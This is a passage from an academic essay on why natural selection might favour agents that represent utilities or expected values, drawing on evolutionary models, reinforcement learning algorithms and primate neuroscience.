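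Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, give a different reason for valuing food. In their model, an agent can accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce, and its probability is $p$ if the agent eats and $q$ if it doesn't. The best rule is to eat whenever

$$p - q > 0.$$

The agent sees only rough signs of these probabilities, from which it forms estimates $\hat p$ and $\hat q$. It gives success a utility of 1 and failure 0, and it also gets a utility of $y$ from the act of eating. It therefore eats whenever

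$$y + \hat p - \hat q > 0.$$

If the agent always interpreted the signs correctly, the best value of $y$ would be zero. It would eat only because it understood that eating helped it to reproduce. But suppose it underestimates the benefit of food. One day its chance of success is 0.90 if it eats and 0.85 if it doesn't, but it estimates 0.86 and 0.88. With $y = 0$ it would wrongly refuse the food, but with $y = 0.07$ it eats, because 0.86 + 0.07 is greater than 0.88.

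The next day a predator is near the food, and the true chances are 0.70 and 0.85. The agent estimates $\hat p = 0.66$ and $\hat q = 0.88$. The sum $y + \hat p - \hat q$ is −0.15, so the agent correctly refuses the food. A fixed liking for food corrects the agent's consistent error and still lets it respond to danger.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can adjust tastes far more easily than correct understanding. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others, selection will favour whichever do better, however complicated the effects of carrots are. To build in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects, selection would have to find a much more complicated design by trial and error. They estimate that a fairly complete account of basic grammar would fill a couple of dozen pages, while what we know about nutrition would fill thousands.

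The utility of an action therefore need not match its full value to fitness. It only has to make up for the part of that value that the agent fails to appreciate. If an agent likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it, it doesn't need to like courtship as well. Only errors in close decisions matter, because a small change in $y$ affects only choices about which the agent was almost indifferent. The best $y$ is thus the one for which eating and refusing are equally good for fitness, on average, when the agent is almost indifferent between them.

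This can produce utilities that look irrational. Suppose an agent's beliefs about hunting are fairly reliable, but it is too quick to conclude from a few good years that famine is unlikely. It should trust its own judgement about whether to hunt, but rarely refuse food already in front of it. A high utility for meat would make it hunt when that is too dangerous, while a low one would make it refuse meat too often.

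Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that selection might combine a moderate utility for eating meat with a loss of utility from leaving available meat uneaten. If the utility were 3 units and the loss 4, the agent would have an incentive of 7 units to eat a steak on the table, but only 3 to seek out a distant one. This would help to explain why people find cashews hard to resist on the coffee table but easy to leave in the pantry.

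The model assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, so it cannot explain why agents would do so. In the simplest case, the agent wouldn't need a utility for eating, because it could simply eat unless the estimated disadvantage was greater than 0.07. The number would then be a threshold, like the one that selection adjusts in the jellyfish that swim away from strong touches. It would make more sense to call it a value if the agent used it in many decisions, such as whether to hunt, steal or share.

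### Utilities as corrections to expected fitness

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, obtained a more general version of this result. The agent's fitness $W$ depends on its action $x$ and on the state of the world. Selection has in effect responded to one kind of evidence about that state, $s$, such as the long-term benefits of fatty food. The agent has another kind, $t$, such as where its prey is today. The agent doesn't know $s$, and its utility function cannot depend on $t$. Under certain assumptions, for instance that each action has diminishing returns, Rayo and Robson proved that the agent will still make the best use of both kinds of evidence if its utility is

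$$U = W + \alpha(x, s).$$

The term $\alpha(x,s)$ is a bonus or penalty for the action itself. The agent calculates the expected value of $W$ from what it can observe, and $\alpha$ corrects for factors it can't observe. Such an agent would give up some expected offspring for more food, but this would improve its choices because its expectations are incomplete.

Rayo and Robson acknowledge that an automaton could do equally well if selection could specify the best action for every combination of $s$ and $t$, leaving the agent only to carry it out. They reject this as a description of humans, who constantly draw inferences and adjust their choices accordingly. Like Schulz, they suggest that an immense list of instructions would be inefficient, but they call this argument speculative.

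### A simulation of evolving utilities

In *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, Korb and Brumley (2015) simulated Samuelson and Swinkels's model and asked whether animals will evolve to enjoy what is good for their fitness. They read Samuelson and Swinkels as claiming that utility and fitness are unrelated, because utility only fills gaps in an agent's predictions. They replied that the gaps may follow a pattern. For example, if agents tend to underestimate the benefits of good actions, those actions will acquire positive utilities.

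Each simulation started with 40 agents on a grid of 41 by 41 squares. Every agent inherited a utility $y$ for an action A and estimates of its chances of reproducing if it did A and if it did not. It did A if its estimates and its utility together favoured A. A successful agent placed one offspring on a neighbouring square, with small random changes to any inherited numbers that were free to evolve. Korb and Brumley ran each setting 30 times, for 501 steps each time.

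In the first experiment, the estimates were fixed and only the utilities evolved. The average correlation between an agent's utility and its number of offspring was 0.012 when agents underestimated both actions and −0.0125 when they overestimated A. Both differ from zero by more than chance would explain, but in each case utility accounted for less than 0.02% of the variation in offspring.

In the second experiment, Korb and Brumley varied when the utilities and the estimates began to evolve. The table gives the average utility of A at the end.

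| What evolves | A underestimated at first | A estimated correctly at first | A overestimated at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility from the start, estimates from step 150 | 0.838 | 0.735 | 0.660 |
| Both from the start | 0.630 | 0.583 | 0.524 |
| Estimates from the start, utility from step 150 | 0.402 | 0.379 | 0.363 |
| Neither | 0.231 | 0.186 | 0.138 |

Utilities were highest when they began to evolve before the estimates did. Korb and Brumley think that in nature, too, feelings drove behaviour first and prediction came later. On their view, utility would have been tied to fitness from the start, because animals that enjoyed harmful things and could not predict the harm would have died out.

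The simulation is not a good test of whether utilities exactly fill the gap in an agent's predictions. If they did, they should have become negative when agents overestimated A, but they were positive in every setting. This is probably because the chances of reproducing from each action stayed the same throughout a run. An agent only had to favour the better action, and once its utility was high enough for that, a higher one did not change its behaviour. Samuelson and Swinkels had pointed out that the problem becomes trivial if these chances never change, since selection can reward the right action.

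Each agent represents utility explicitly, as a number that helps determine its choice. But Korb and Brumley gave the agents that number, and did not make them compete with agents of a different design. The number is also hard to tell apart from a belief, because only the sum $y + \hat p - \hat q$ affects what an agent does, so a liking for A and an overestimate of its benefits lead to the same behaviour.

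### How finely should an agent measure value?

Robson and Robalino are more explicit about mechanism. They distinguish three ideas of utility, taken from earlier work by Robson and Samuelson. Representational utility is only a tool for describing behaviour. Substantive utility is activity in the brain that drives choice. Hedonic utility is substantive utility that the agent also experiences as pleasure. They defend substantive utility, partly on the evidence of recordings from monkeys, and are more tentative about hedonic utility.

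If utility is activity in the brain, it will be noisy, and an agent may be unable to tell two similar values apart. Robson and Robalino model this with $N$ thresholds that divide the possible outcomes into $N + 1$ intervals. The agent can tell only which interval an outcome falls into, so when two outcomes fall into the same interval, it guesses and is wrong half the time.

With a single threshold, the agent makes the fewest mistakes if half of all outcomes fall on each side. Two random outcomes then land on the same side half the time, so the agent chooses wrongly a quarter of the time. In general, the best thresholds make all the intervals equally likely, and the probability of a mistake is

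$$\frac{1}{2(N+1)}.$$

Nine thresholds reduce it to 5%. A tenth would reduce it only to about 4.5%, so a very fine scale is unlikely to be worth its cost. If each threshold used resources worth as much to the agent as avoiding half a percentage point of mistakes, nine would be the best number. (This way of counting treats all mistakes as equally serious, although confusing two nearly equal outcomes usually does little harm.)

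The best thresholds depend on which outcomes are common, so they should move when conditions change. Robson and Robalino describe a simple rule in which the thresholds on either side of an interval move slightly closer together whenever an outcome falls into it. Intervals therefore shrink where outcomes are frequent, and the agent becomes better at telling those outcomes apart. If the steps are small enough, the thresholds end up close to their best positions in the long run.

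In one simulation with nine thresholds, outcomes between 0 and 1 were equally likely for 20,000 periods, and then high outcomes became much more common. Average utility rose sharply, then fell back to its original level even though conditions remained better. Psychologists call this pattern the hedonic treadmill. An outcome of 0.75 would have exceeded seven of the nine thresholds at first, but only two after the thresholds adjusted.

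In this model the agent represents value explicitly, because it has an internal state that ranks outcomes and determines its choices. But Robson and Robalino assume this feature and work out its consequences. The agent's scale is useful for comparing the options available at one time, but it is a poor record of how good life is from one period to the next.

### The utility that guides a choice and the utility that follows

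A moving scale causes a problem for an agent that looks ahead. In 1998, David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman reported that students in Michigan and California were about equally satisfied with their lives, although those in Michigan predicted that people in California would be happier. They concluded that someone might move to California in the mistaken belief that it would make them happier. Psychologists distinguish decision utility, which guides a choice, from experienced utility, which the person gets afterwards.

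Robson and Samuelson argue that selection could favour such a difference. Their agent makes two choices, one after the other, and its total fitness is the sum of what it gains in each period:

$$z = z_1 + z_2$$

The agent uses one utility function, $V_1(z)$, for the first choice and another, $V_2(z \mid z_1)$, for the second, which can depend on how the first period turned out. Robson and Samuelson assume that utility has an upper and a lower limit and that the agent can confuse utilities that are very close. If either assumption were dropped, both functions could simply measure total fitness.

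Suppose that moving leads to a total fitness between 60 and 80, depending on what the agent does later, and that staying leads to a total between 40 and 60. Utility can range from 0 to 1, and the agent cannot detect a difference smaller than 0.1. To compare moving with staying, it needs a utility scale that covers fitness from 40 to 80, so the smallest difference it can detect is 4 units of fitness. Once it has moved, only totals from 60 to 80 are possible. If the scale now covers only that range, the agent can detect differences as small as 2 units, and so makes better decisions in its new home.

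The drawback is that a typical result after moving, 70, now has a utility of 0.5. If the agent had stayed, the scale would have run from 40 to 60, and a typical result, 50, would also have had a utility of 0.5. An agent that correctly predicted these experiences would see no reason to move, and would lose 20 units of fitness by staying. It does better if it doesn't foresee the adjustment and compares the two results on the wide scale, where 70 has a utility of 0.75 and 50 has a utility of 0.25.

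So the psychologists may be right that people mispredict how satisfied they will be, but it doesn't follow that the choice is a mistake by the standard of fitness, which is a different standard from what is good for the person.

Robson and Samuelson treat utilities as the product of chemical processes in the brain, so this is another model of explicit representation. The agent need not understand how its actions affect its fitness. It could learn which actions lead to high utilities, and then act as if it understood. Their argument also implies that a brain signal for how rewarding an outcome was may not have guided the choice.

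### How elaborate can an evolved utility function become?

These models do little to show whether a utility function is worth its added complexity when a simpler design is available. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton compare the two designs directly, for agents that play games against each other. One type always performs a fixed action. The other maximises a utility function equal to its own payoff plus $\alpha$ times its opponent's payoff, so it is altruistic if $\alpha$ is positive and spiteful if $\alpha$ is negative.

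If the agents play only one game, and maximising utility reduces fitness even slightly, selection favours the fixed action. The only stable population is then one in which everyone performs the action that is the best reply to itself.

With several games, an agent with fixed actions may need a different action for each. DiGiovanni and colleagues charge it a cost $k$ for every distinct action it stores. The utility maximiser stores only $\alpha$, so it pays $k$ once, plus a cost $r$ for the extra computation. If both types earned the same payoffs, the utility maximiser would do better against an agent with $n$ distinct actions when

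$$(n - 1)k > r.$$

In practice, the agent with fixed actions can fit each action exactly to its game, so $k$ usually has to be larger than this. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten agents playing two games for 30 rounds of evolution. In each game, the players chose how much effort to make, and one player's effort either helped or harmed the other. With $r$ set at 0.00001, utility maximisers took over in most of the simulated environments when $k$ was 0.001 or 0.002.

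Fixed actions won when the two games were almost the same or when one of them was extremely rare. In the two most similar games, the best efforts were about 0.498 and 0.500, so a single stored number was enough for both. By contrast, the best effort was 0.40 in a game with fairly strong harmful effects and 0.67 in one with equally strong helpful effects.

DiGiovanni and colleagues accept that $k$ may look unrealistically large compared with $r$. They reply that an animal develops its general ability to make decisions only once, whereas it has to learn each special response and recognise when to use it. This is plausible, but they did not measure $k$ or $r$ in a real animal.

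The fitness penalty for complexity also limits how elaborate a utility function can become. Earlier theorists had argued that populations with wasteful habits could not last, because mutants with a "secret handshake" could invade by copying the residents' behaviour towards residents while co-operating with each other. In one version, the mutant is indifferent between all outcomes, so it can choose its behaviour to suit its opponent. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this takes more computation than ordinary utility maximisation. If so, the mutants cannot invade a population that plays the stable fixed action, because they do no better against the residents and suffer a larger fitness penalty for complexity. The researchers proved this for a single game and conjecture a similar result for several games.

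However, their comparison leaves out a third kind of agent. In these games, the best level of effort for an agent that cares only about its own payoff is $1/(2 - \kappa)$ when its opponent chooses the same level, where $\kappa$ measures how much one player's effort helps or harms the other. An agent that could detect $\kappa$ could apply this formula to every game, without needing a separate action for each game or a utility function.

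## Could an agent do as well without expected values?

Most of the models in the previous section assume that agents have values and predict which values selection would favour. Spurrett's argument in *The Priority of Preferences* bears on why agents would have values at all. He points to computer programs that use rewards to learn to choose well, without a model of how their world works. He concludes that preferences can be useful to an agent without beliefs, and so could have evolved before beliefs.

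### Learning values from prediction errors

A model, in this sense, is information about what leads to what. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* gives the example of an agent that represents the fact that a left turn at a junction leads to Cedar Street. A model-free agent has no such information, but it can still learn that turning left there is a good idea.

Q-learning is a standard way to do this. The agent stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of each action $a$ in each state $s$, assuming that it chooses well afterwards. When the agent takes the action, receives a reward $r$ and finds itself in a new state $s'$, it revises the estimate:

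$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the agent now has reason to expect and what it expected before. The learning rate $\alpha$ determines how much of the gap the agent closes, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards.

Suppose an animal in a meadow can walk to a pond, which takes effort worth −1, and then drink, which is worth 6. Let $\alpha$ be 0.5 and $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let every estimate start at 0. On the first trip, the value of walking falls to −0.5, because the animal has felt the effort and does not yet expect anything from the pond. It then drinks, and the value of drinking rises to 3. On the second trip, walking again brings −1, but now it leads to a place where the best action has a value of 3. The new evidence is −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7, which is 2.2 more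 than the old estimate, so the value of walking rises by 1.1 to 0.6. (Staying in the meadow still has a value of 0, so the animal would make the second trip only if it sometimes tried actions that looked worse.)

An animal that learned only from immediate rewards would never learn to favour the walk. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* describes the same problem for longer sequences in which only the last action brings a reward. The solution is for each state to acquire value from the next, so that value spreads back to the start. In the pond example, the values settle at 6 for drinking and 4.4 for walking. The animal then walks to the pond without having stored the fact that walking leads there.

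### Could preferences have come before beliefs?

Spurrett argues that beliefs and desires need not have evolved together, even though a desire for food seems useless to someone with no idea where the food is. Two things can work well together even if one came long before the other. For example, a process for storing food in tins was patented more than forty years before there was a general-purpose tin-opener. He thinks beliefs are less likely to have come first, because information about the world helps an animal only if it affects what the animal does.

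One objection is that a model-free agent must at least recognise that it is at a pond, which is already a kind of belief. Spurrett thinks counting such recognition as belief would make the notion of belief trivial. Recognising a pond is a response to something present, while a belief-like state should be available even when its cue is absent. Sea slugs can learn from rewards to some extent, but researchers have not found that their behaviour depends on stored information about absent things.

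Spurrett also admits that "model-free" programs are often given a lot of information. A program that learns chess usually receives the exact position of every piece, so it doesn't have to recognise the pieces by sight. Many of these programs also have no body to control. He therefore adds the argument about final common paths, which explains how animals with multi-purpose limbs could use preferences even without a model of the world. He claims only that preferences could have come first.

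This is a good argument that reward learning can work without a model of the world. Whether reward learning needs preferences is a separate question.

### Learning what to do but not what it is worth

According to *Implicit Value Updating Explains Transitive Inference Performance*, people typically assume that a model-free algorithm stores an expected reward for each action. But some model-free learners do not. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. In a simple version, the agent has a strength $h(a)$ for each action and takes that action with probability

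$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{h(a)}}{\sum_b e^{h(b)}}$$

If action $a$ brings a reward of $r$, the agent changes its strengths as follows:

$$h(a) \leftarrow h(a) + \alpha r\,[1 - \pi(a)]$$

$$h(b) \leftarrow h(b) - \alpha r\,\pi(b) \quad \text{for every other action } b$$

Suppose an animal at the pond can drink for a reward of 6 or graze for a reward of 5. Both actions start with a strength of 0, so each has a probability of 0.5, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. If the animal drinks, the strength of drinking rises by 0.1 × 6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and the strength of grazing falls by 0.3. The probability of drinking is now about 0.65, and the animal no longer needs to remember the reward of 6.

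Computer scientists often call these strengths "preferences", but they are not estimates of reward. A Q-learner's values would settle at 6 and 5, whereas with the policy-gradient rule the gap between the two strengths tends to keep growing, more and more slowly, as long as one action yields more reward. A large difference in reward over a few trials can produce the same gap as a small difference over many. On average, a difference of 1 takes about five times as many trials to produce a given gap as a difference of 5. So we cannot work out from the strengths alone how much better drinking is.

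Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021), in *Value-free reinforcement learning*, propose policy optimisation as a minimal model of operant behaviour, which is behaviour that animals learn through its consequences. Some evidence supports this approach. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* compares two models of how nine mice learned to collect a reward that followed a signal. One model learned values and the other adjusted a policy directly, and both had the same number of adjustable settings. The policy model fitted the behaviour significantly better. A study of nine mice in one task can't settle how animals learn in general, but it does mean we can't assume that an animal stores values just because it learns from reward.

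### Does a policy already contain preferences?

Spurrett gives two reasons for thinking that reward learning involves preferences. The first is that a policy makes some actions better than, or as good as, others in a given state, which he thinks is exactly what preferences do. As the first section noted, a bare list with one action per state doesn't do this. A policy that gives probabilities does rank the actions, but by how often the agent should take them, which can differ from how good they are.

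For example, suppose a rabbit can hide in one of two burrows and a fox has time to search only one. Searching the first burrow always finds a rabbit hiding there, but searching the second finds it only half the time. When both animals use their best strategies, the rabbit hides in the second burrow two-thirds of the time, and the fox searches there equally often. The rabbit's policy favours the second burrow, even though its chance of surviving is two-thirds in either one.

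Spurrett's other reason is that "Reinforcement is evaluative". Any learner, including the policy-gradient learner, must respond differently to a reward of 6 and a reward of 5. But the policy-gradient learner evaluates only outcomes that have already happened. A reward influences its later choices only by changing the strengths of actions, and it never compares what it expects from drinking with what it expects from grazing. So if an animal learns from rewards, we can infer that something in it registers how good outcomes are, but not that it represents the expected value of its actions.

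Spurrett could reply that any internal state that ranks actions is a preference, so the strengths count as preferences. His argument that preferences could have come before beliefs would then still hold. But he also describes preferences as states that "approximately token expected utilities", and the strengths do not fit that description.

### Habits that ignore rewards

Some learning may not require an evaluation of outcomes. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, built a model in which an agent strengthens a habit whenever it performs the action, whether or not the action is rewarded. In a simple rule of this kind, each repetition moves the habit's strength a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, so ten repetitions raise it from 0 to about 0.65.

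The rival view is that habits are stored action values, as *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* explains. Both views account for the classic finding that, after long training, animals keep responding even when the reward has lost its appeal. The animal may be relying on an outdated value, or it may never have stored one. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, tried to separate the two explanations by varying the frequency of a response independently of its value. People who had made a choice more often in training showed a stronger habit in the later test. This kind of habit had little relation to value-based measures of habit.

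Repetition strengthens bad habits as readily as good ones, so some other process has to choose good actions first. In Miller and colleagues' model, a goal-directed system evaluates outcomes, and the actions it often chooses become habits. An animal might therefore need values to establish a behaviour but not to maintain it. However, a policy-gradient learner or natural selection could also have supplied the good behaviour.

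### How value estimates can help a policy learner

*Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) objects that policy-gradient methods still need values for learning, even though they don't need them for acting. In the standard theory, the learner's goal is to maximise its expected total reward, and the best way to change its policy to achieve this depends on how valuable its actions are. The simple learner at the pond uses the reward it has just received as a stand-in for this value.

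A single reward can be a very poor guide to which action is better. At the start, drinking raises the strength of drinking by 0.3, but grazing lowers it by 0.25, even though drinking is better. The two actions are equally likely, so the strength rises by 0.025 on average. That is the right direction, but each step is at least ten times as large as the average.

Now suppose the animal also estimates the average reward at the pond, 5.5, and learns from the difference between this estimate and the reward it gets. After drinking, the difference is +0.5, and the strength of drinking rises by 0.025. After grazing, the difference is −0.5, so the strength of grazing falls and that of drinking again rises by 0.025. The average change is the same as before, but the noise has gone, though some would remain if the reward for each action varied. Computer scientists call this design actor–critic, where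 the actor is the policy and the critic is the estimate of value.

So selection might favour representing value even in agents that choose using a policy. But this isn't the advantage that Spurrett's efficiency rationale describes. The critic in this example estimates the value of being at the pond, not the value of each action there, and it affects only learning. If the animal had finished learning and conditions never changed, it would choose the same way without the critic.

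An agent can combine the values of actions, which gives them an advantage over strengths. The learning agent of Dulberg and colleagues had a separate network for each need, and it chose a move by adding up the networks' values. Adding up strengths would work less well, because a network could have larger strengths just from having had more practice, and so dominate the choice. This gives Spurrett a better argument for action values than reward learning does, at least for animals that have to meet several needs at once.

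### When is a ranking not enough?

An agent that ranks all its available actions correctly can choose the best one without knowing how much better it is than the others. The size of the difference matters when the agent has to work out the ranking from something else.

One such case is an action with uncertain outcomes. Suppose two agents both rank a good outcome above a fair one and a fair one above a bad one. The utilities of the bad, fair and good outcomes are 0, 1 and 4 for the first agent, and 0, 3 and 4 for the second. Each agent can choose either the fair outcome for certain or a gamble with an equal chance of the good and bad outcomes. The gamble has an expected utility of 2 for both, so the first agent should gamble and the second should not, even though they rank the outcomes in the same order. The same problem arises when an action serves several needs, as with the fruit that contained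 some water and some energy.

The size of rewards also matters for learning. Suppose one action always brings a reward of 2, while another brings 3 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. An agent that remembered only which action had done better more often would choose the second, although its average reward is −0.2.

An agent may also use amounts to decide when to experiment. *A view-based decision mechanism for rewards in the primate amygdala* models animals' choices between two objects with the rule

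$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(V_A - V_B)}}$$

where $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the learned values and $\beta$ determines how strongly choices depend on them. If $\beta$ is 1, the agent chooses the better object 62% of the time when the difference in value is 0.5, and 95% of the time when it is 3. It therefore experiments most when a mistake would lose it little. An agent with only a ranking could not make this distinction. (For two actions, the policy-gradient learner's rule has the same form, with strengths in place of values. This is one reason why it is hard to tell from choices alone which kind of learner made them.)

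None of this requires the agent to represent probabilities, as the lottery in the first section showed. But representing them separately from utilities is useful when the chances change and the agent finds out before it chooses. If the agent learned that the chance of winning the lottery had risen from 0.2 to 0.5, it could calculate the new expected utility, 0.5 × 4 = 2, and switch at once to the lottery from the sure £100, which has a utility of 1. An agent with only a running average would have to discover the change by playing, and it would rarely play while its estimate was below 1.

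### Risks that affect everyone at once

So far, we have assumed that an agent should choose the action with the highest average value. Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, explains why natural selection does not always favour this choice. What selection favours depends on whether a risk falls on individuals separately or on the whole population together. Predators often catch some animals and miss others, but a harsh winter can affect them all.

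Suppose one type of animal always has 2 offspring, while another type gambles, with an equal chance of having 1 or 3.6. The gamblers have 2.3 offspring on average. If there are many gamblers and each one's luck is independent, their numbers multiply by about 2.3 each generation. After 20 generations, each original gambler has about 17 million descendants on average, compared with about 1 million for each original animal of the safe type.

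Now suppose the outcome depends on the weather, so that in any generation either all the gamblers have 1 offspring or all of them have 3.6. In a typical run of 20 generations, with ten good and ten bad, their numbers multiply by $3.6^{10}$, or about 366,000, which is little more than a third of the safe type's growth. Because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, the relevant average is the geometric mean, $\sqrt{1 \times 3.6}$, or about 1.90, which is less than the safe type's 2.

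The *expected* number of gamblers still grows by a factor of 2.3 per generation, but only because a few extremely lucky histories pull up the average. If the two types start equally common, the chance that the gamblers are ahead is about 41% after 20 generations, 11% after 200 and less than 1% after 1,000.

### When does this still count as expected utility?

Okasha uses a model by McNamara and Robson that covers both kinds of risk. Write $p(s)$ for the probability of each kind of year and $r(s)$ for the average number of offspring that a type has in such a year. In a very large population, selection favours the type with the highest value of

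$$\sum_s p(s)\log r(s)$$

This is the logarithm of the type's long-run growth per generation. The table applies it to the gamblers, assuming good and bad years are equally likely. In every row, each gambler has an even chance of having 1 or 3.6 offspring overall.

| How the risk falls | Average in a bad year | Average in a good year | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| On each gambler separately | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
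| Partly shared: 20% succeed in a bad year, 80% in a good one | 1.52 | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| On all gamblers together | 1.00 | 3.60 | 1.90 |

If all risks are individual, an animal makes the choices that selection favours by maximising expected utility, with its number of offspring as the utility. If all risks are shared, it can do so by using the logarithm of that number instead. The sure 2 offspring then have a utility of about 0.69, while the gamble has an expected utility of 0.64.

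But no utility function that depends only on the animal's own offspring gives the right answer in all three rows. The animal's own odds are the same in each row, so the function would value the gamble the same each time. Yet the gamble is better than the sure 2 in the first two rows and worse in the third. Okasha explains that the simple fit with expected utility fails whenever individual and shared risks combine.

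A 1996 paper by Robson gives an example with two options. Under option A, there is an even chance that everyone has 9 offspring or that everyone has 1. Under option B, each animal independently has an even chance of having 8.5 or 1. Selection favours animals that choose B, because the population's long-run growth factor per generation is 4.75 under B and only 3 under A. This is so even though A seems better for an individual, since it offers the same odds and more offspring in the good outcome.

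Okasha shows that expected utility can be restored if the animal's utility is its number of offspring *relative to the population average*. This idea comes from work by Curry and Grafen. It works only if the average is that of a population that already follows the best strategy, which may involve chance. When the weather decides, a type whose members each gamble with probability 3/8 averages 1.625 offspring in bad years and 2.6 in good ones. Its long-run growth is about 2.06, which is better than always gambling or always playing safe. Biologists call this bet-hedging. In a population of this type, the safe option brings an expected relative number of

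$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2}{1.625} + \frac{2}{2.6}\right) = 1$$

and the gamble also brings 1. An animal that maximised this quantity would have no reason to depart from the strategy. In a population where every animal played safe, by contrast, the gamble would have an expected relative value of 1.15, although a line that always gambled would almost certainly lose out in the end.

The animal could also make the right choice by valuing each outcome by its own number of offspring and giving bad years extra weight. In the bet-hedging population, it would have to weight a bad year as if its probability were about 0.62 instead of 0.5. Okasha compares this with economic theories in which people weight outcomes by something other than their probabilities. The same behaviour therefore maximises expected utility if we measure outcomes relative to the population, but not if we count only the animal's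 own offspring.

Okasha doubts that most animals could track how well the rest of the population was doing. He thinks selection may only have been able to produce animals that value their own offspring, or things like food and sex that lead to them, and that sometimes violate expected utility theory as a result. This is compatible with Spurrett's account, which does not require preferences to satisfy the theory's axioms. But it means that an animal guided by a perfectly accurate representation of its expected number of offspring would sometimes make choices that selection disfavours.

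### Agents that represent regret

There is another reason selection can favour agents whose internal values differ from fitness. *Smart Representations* (Galeazzi and Franke, 2017) compared agents that represent their fitness payoffs with agents that represent regret. Regret is the difference between what an agent got and the most it could have got, given what the other player did.

Some of the agents treated every move by the other player as equally likely. Others had no probabilities, so they chose the action with the best worst case. Suppose two players each choose between actions I and II. They get 1 each if both choose I, 2 each if both choose II, and nothing if they choose differently. An agent that looks at the worst payoff is indifferent, because either action could bring nothing. An agent that looks at the worst regret chooses II, because it could miss out on 2 by choosing I but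 only 1 by choosing II.

Galeazzi and Franke simulated 100,000 random games with two actions and payoffs from 0 to 10. Among agents without probabilities, those that represented regret averaged about 6.66 and those that represented fitness about 6.49. They proved that regret does better under fairly general conditions in games of this kind.

Regret has no such advantage for agents that use probabilities. For each move the other player might make, calculating regret means subtracting the same amount from every action's payoff, which never changes which action has the highest expected value. The two kinds of agent therefore behave identically, and both maximise expected utility.

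Probabilities became more useful when games had between two and ten actions. Against regret-minimising opponents without probabilities, agents that also lacked probabilities averaged 6.57 if they represented regret and 6.48 if they represented fitness. Both kinds of agent averaged 6.91 with probabilities. When agents made decisions alone, those without probabilities averaged 6.32 with regret and 6.24 with fitness, and those with probabilities averaged 6.66. Representing regret therefore makes up for only part of what agents lose by not having probabilities. Regret types could still spread if agents occasionally lacked probabilities. When both players lacked them in 2% of encounters, a population of regret types was the only stable one, although their advantage over fitness types was only about 0.002 per game.

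All these agents represent values explicitly, because Galeazzi and Franke built them that way. But those that minimise their worst regret do not give each option a fixed value. Suppose an animal can feed at place A, which yields 8 units of food in wet weather and none in dry, or at place B, which yields 3 and 4. Its largest possible regret, the most food it could miss out on, is 4 units at A and 5 at B, so it goes to A. Now add place C, which yields none in wet weather and 10 units in dry. The largest possible regrets become 10 for A, 6 for B and 8 for C, so the animal goes to B. Adding C reverses its choice between A and B, which could not happen if each place had a fixed expected utility.

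## Do animals represent expected values?

Spurrett treats his argument as a prediction that evolution will have given some animals preferences. He thinks many animals have them, although he admits the evidence has substantial gaps. Orderly behaviour can't confirm the prediction, because a policy or a table of responses can produce it too. Researchers have to find a state inside the animal that varies with how good an action or outcome is, and then show that this state helps determine what the animal does. So far they have had more success finding such states than showing that they influence behaviour.

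### Monkeys that choose with their eyes

If preferences influence behaviour where signals for competing movements converge, the system that controls eye movements is a good place to look for them. Only a few muscles move the eyes, and the brain areas that control them are laid out like maps of the places an animal could look. In one of these areas in monkeys, the lateral intraparietal area, each neuron fires most before eye movements to a particular part of the visual field.

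For *Neural correlates of decision variables in parietal cortex*, Platt and Glimcher (1999) recorded from single parietal neurons while monkeys looked at lights to earn fruit juice. In the first experiment, a monkey stared at a central light while two others came on, one of them in the part of the visual field that the neuron responded to. The central light then turned red or green to show which of the two the monkey should look at. Across blocks of about 100 trials, the experimenters varied either the amount of juice for each movement or the probability that it would be the one required. In the second experiment, the monkey could look at either light. Platt and Glimcher estimated how much the monkey valued a movement by comparing the rates at which the two movements had earned juice over the previous ten trials.

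| What varied | Neurons | Neurons that tracked it | Neurons that tracked the movement made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of juice | 40 | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| Probability of the instruction | 20 | 75% | 100% |
| Estimated value, with free choice | 36 | 56% | 89% |

A neuron counts as tracking a variable if its firing varied with that variable at any point in the trial. Most of the effects of value came early. One neuron fired more when a movement would bring 0.26 ml of juice than when the same movement would bring 0.09 ml, but the difference had disappeared by the time the monkey moved its eyes. In the free-choice experiment, some of the effect appeared before the two lights came on, which makes it hard to explain as a response to what the monkey saw. The effects were also small compared with the noise. For one neuron, estimated value accounted for about 4% of the variation in firing from trial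 to trial.

These neurons may just reflect how strongly the monkey is planning each movement. Platt and Glimcher reply that if movement plans compete and the value of each action determines its plan's weight, the brain must contain an estimate of that value. But the strengths in a policy-gradient learner, which are not estimates of value, could also weight the plans. A monkey usually looks more often at the light that brings more reward, so a neuron that tracked the monkey's tendency to look there would seem to track value.

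Dorris and Glimcher (2004), in *Activity in Posterior Parietal Cortex is Correlated with the Relative Subjective Desirability*, found a way to separate the two. They used a game like the one between the fox and the rabbit, where the rabbit favours one burrow although both are equally safe. In their game, an employee can work for a guaranteed wage or risk shirking, and an employer can pay to inspect. Monkeys played the employee against a computer that learned from their choices. Game theory predicted that as inspections became more expensive for the computer, the monkeys would shirk more often, from 10% of the time in one block to 90% in another. But at each equilibrium, the two options should be worth the same to the monkey on average, since otherwise it would always choose the better one.

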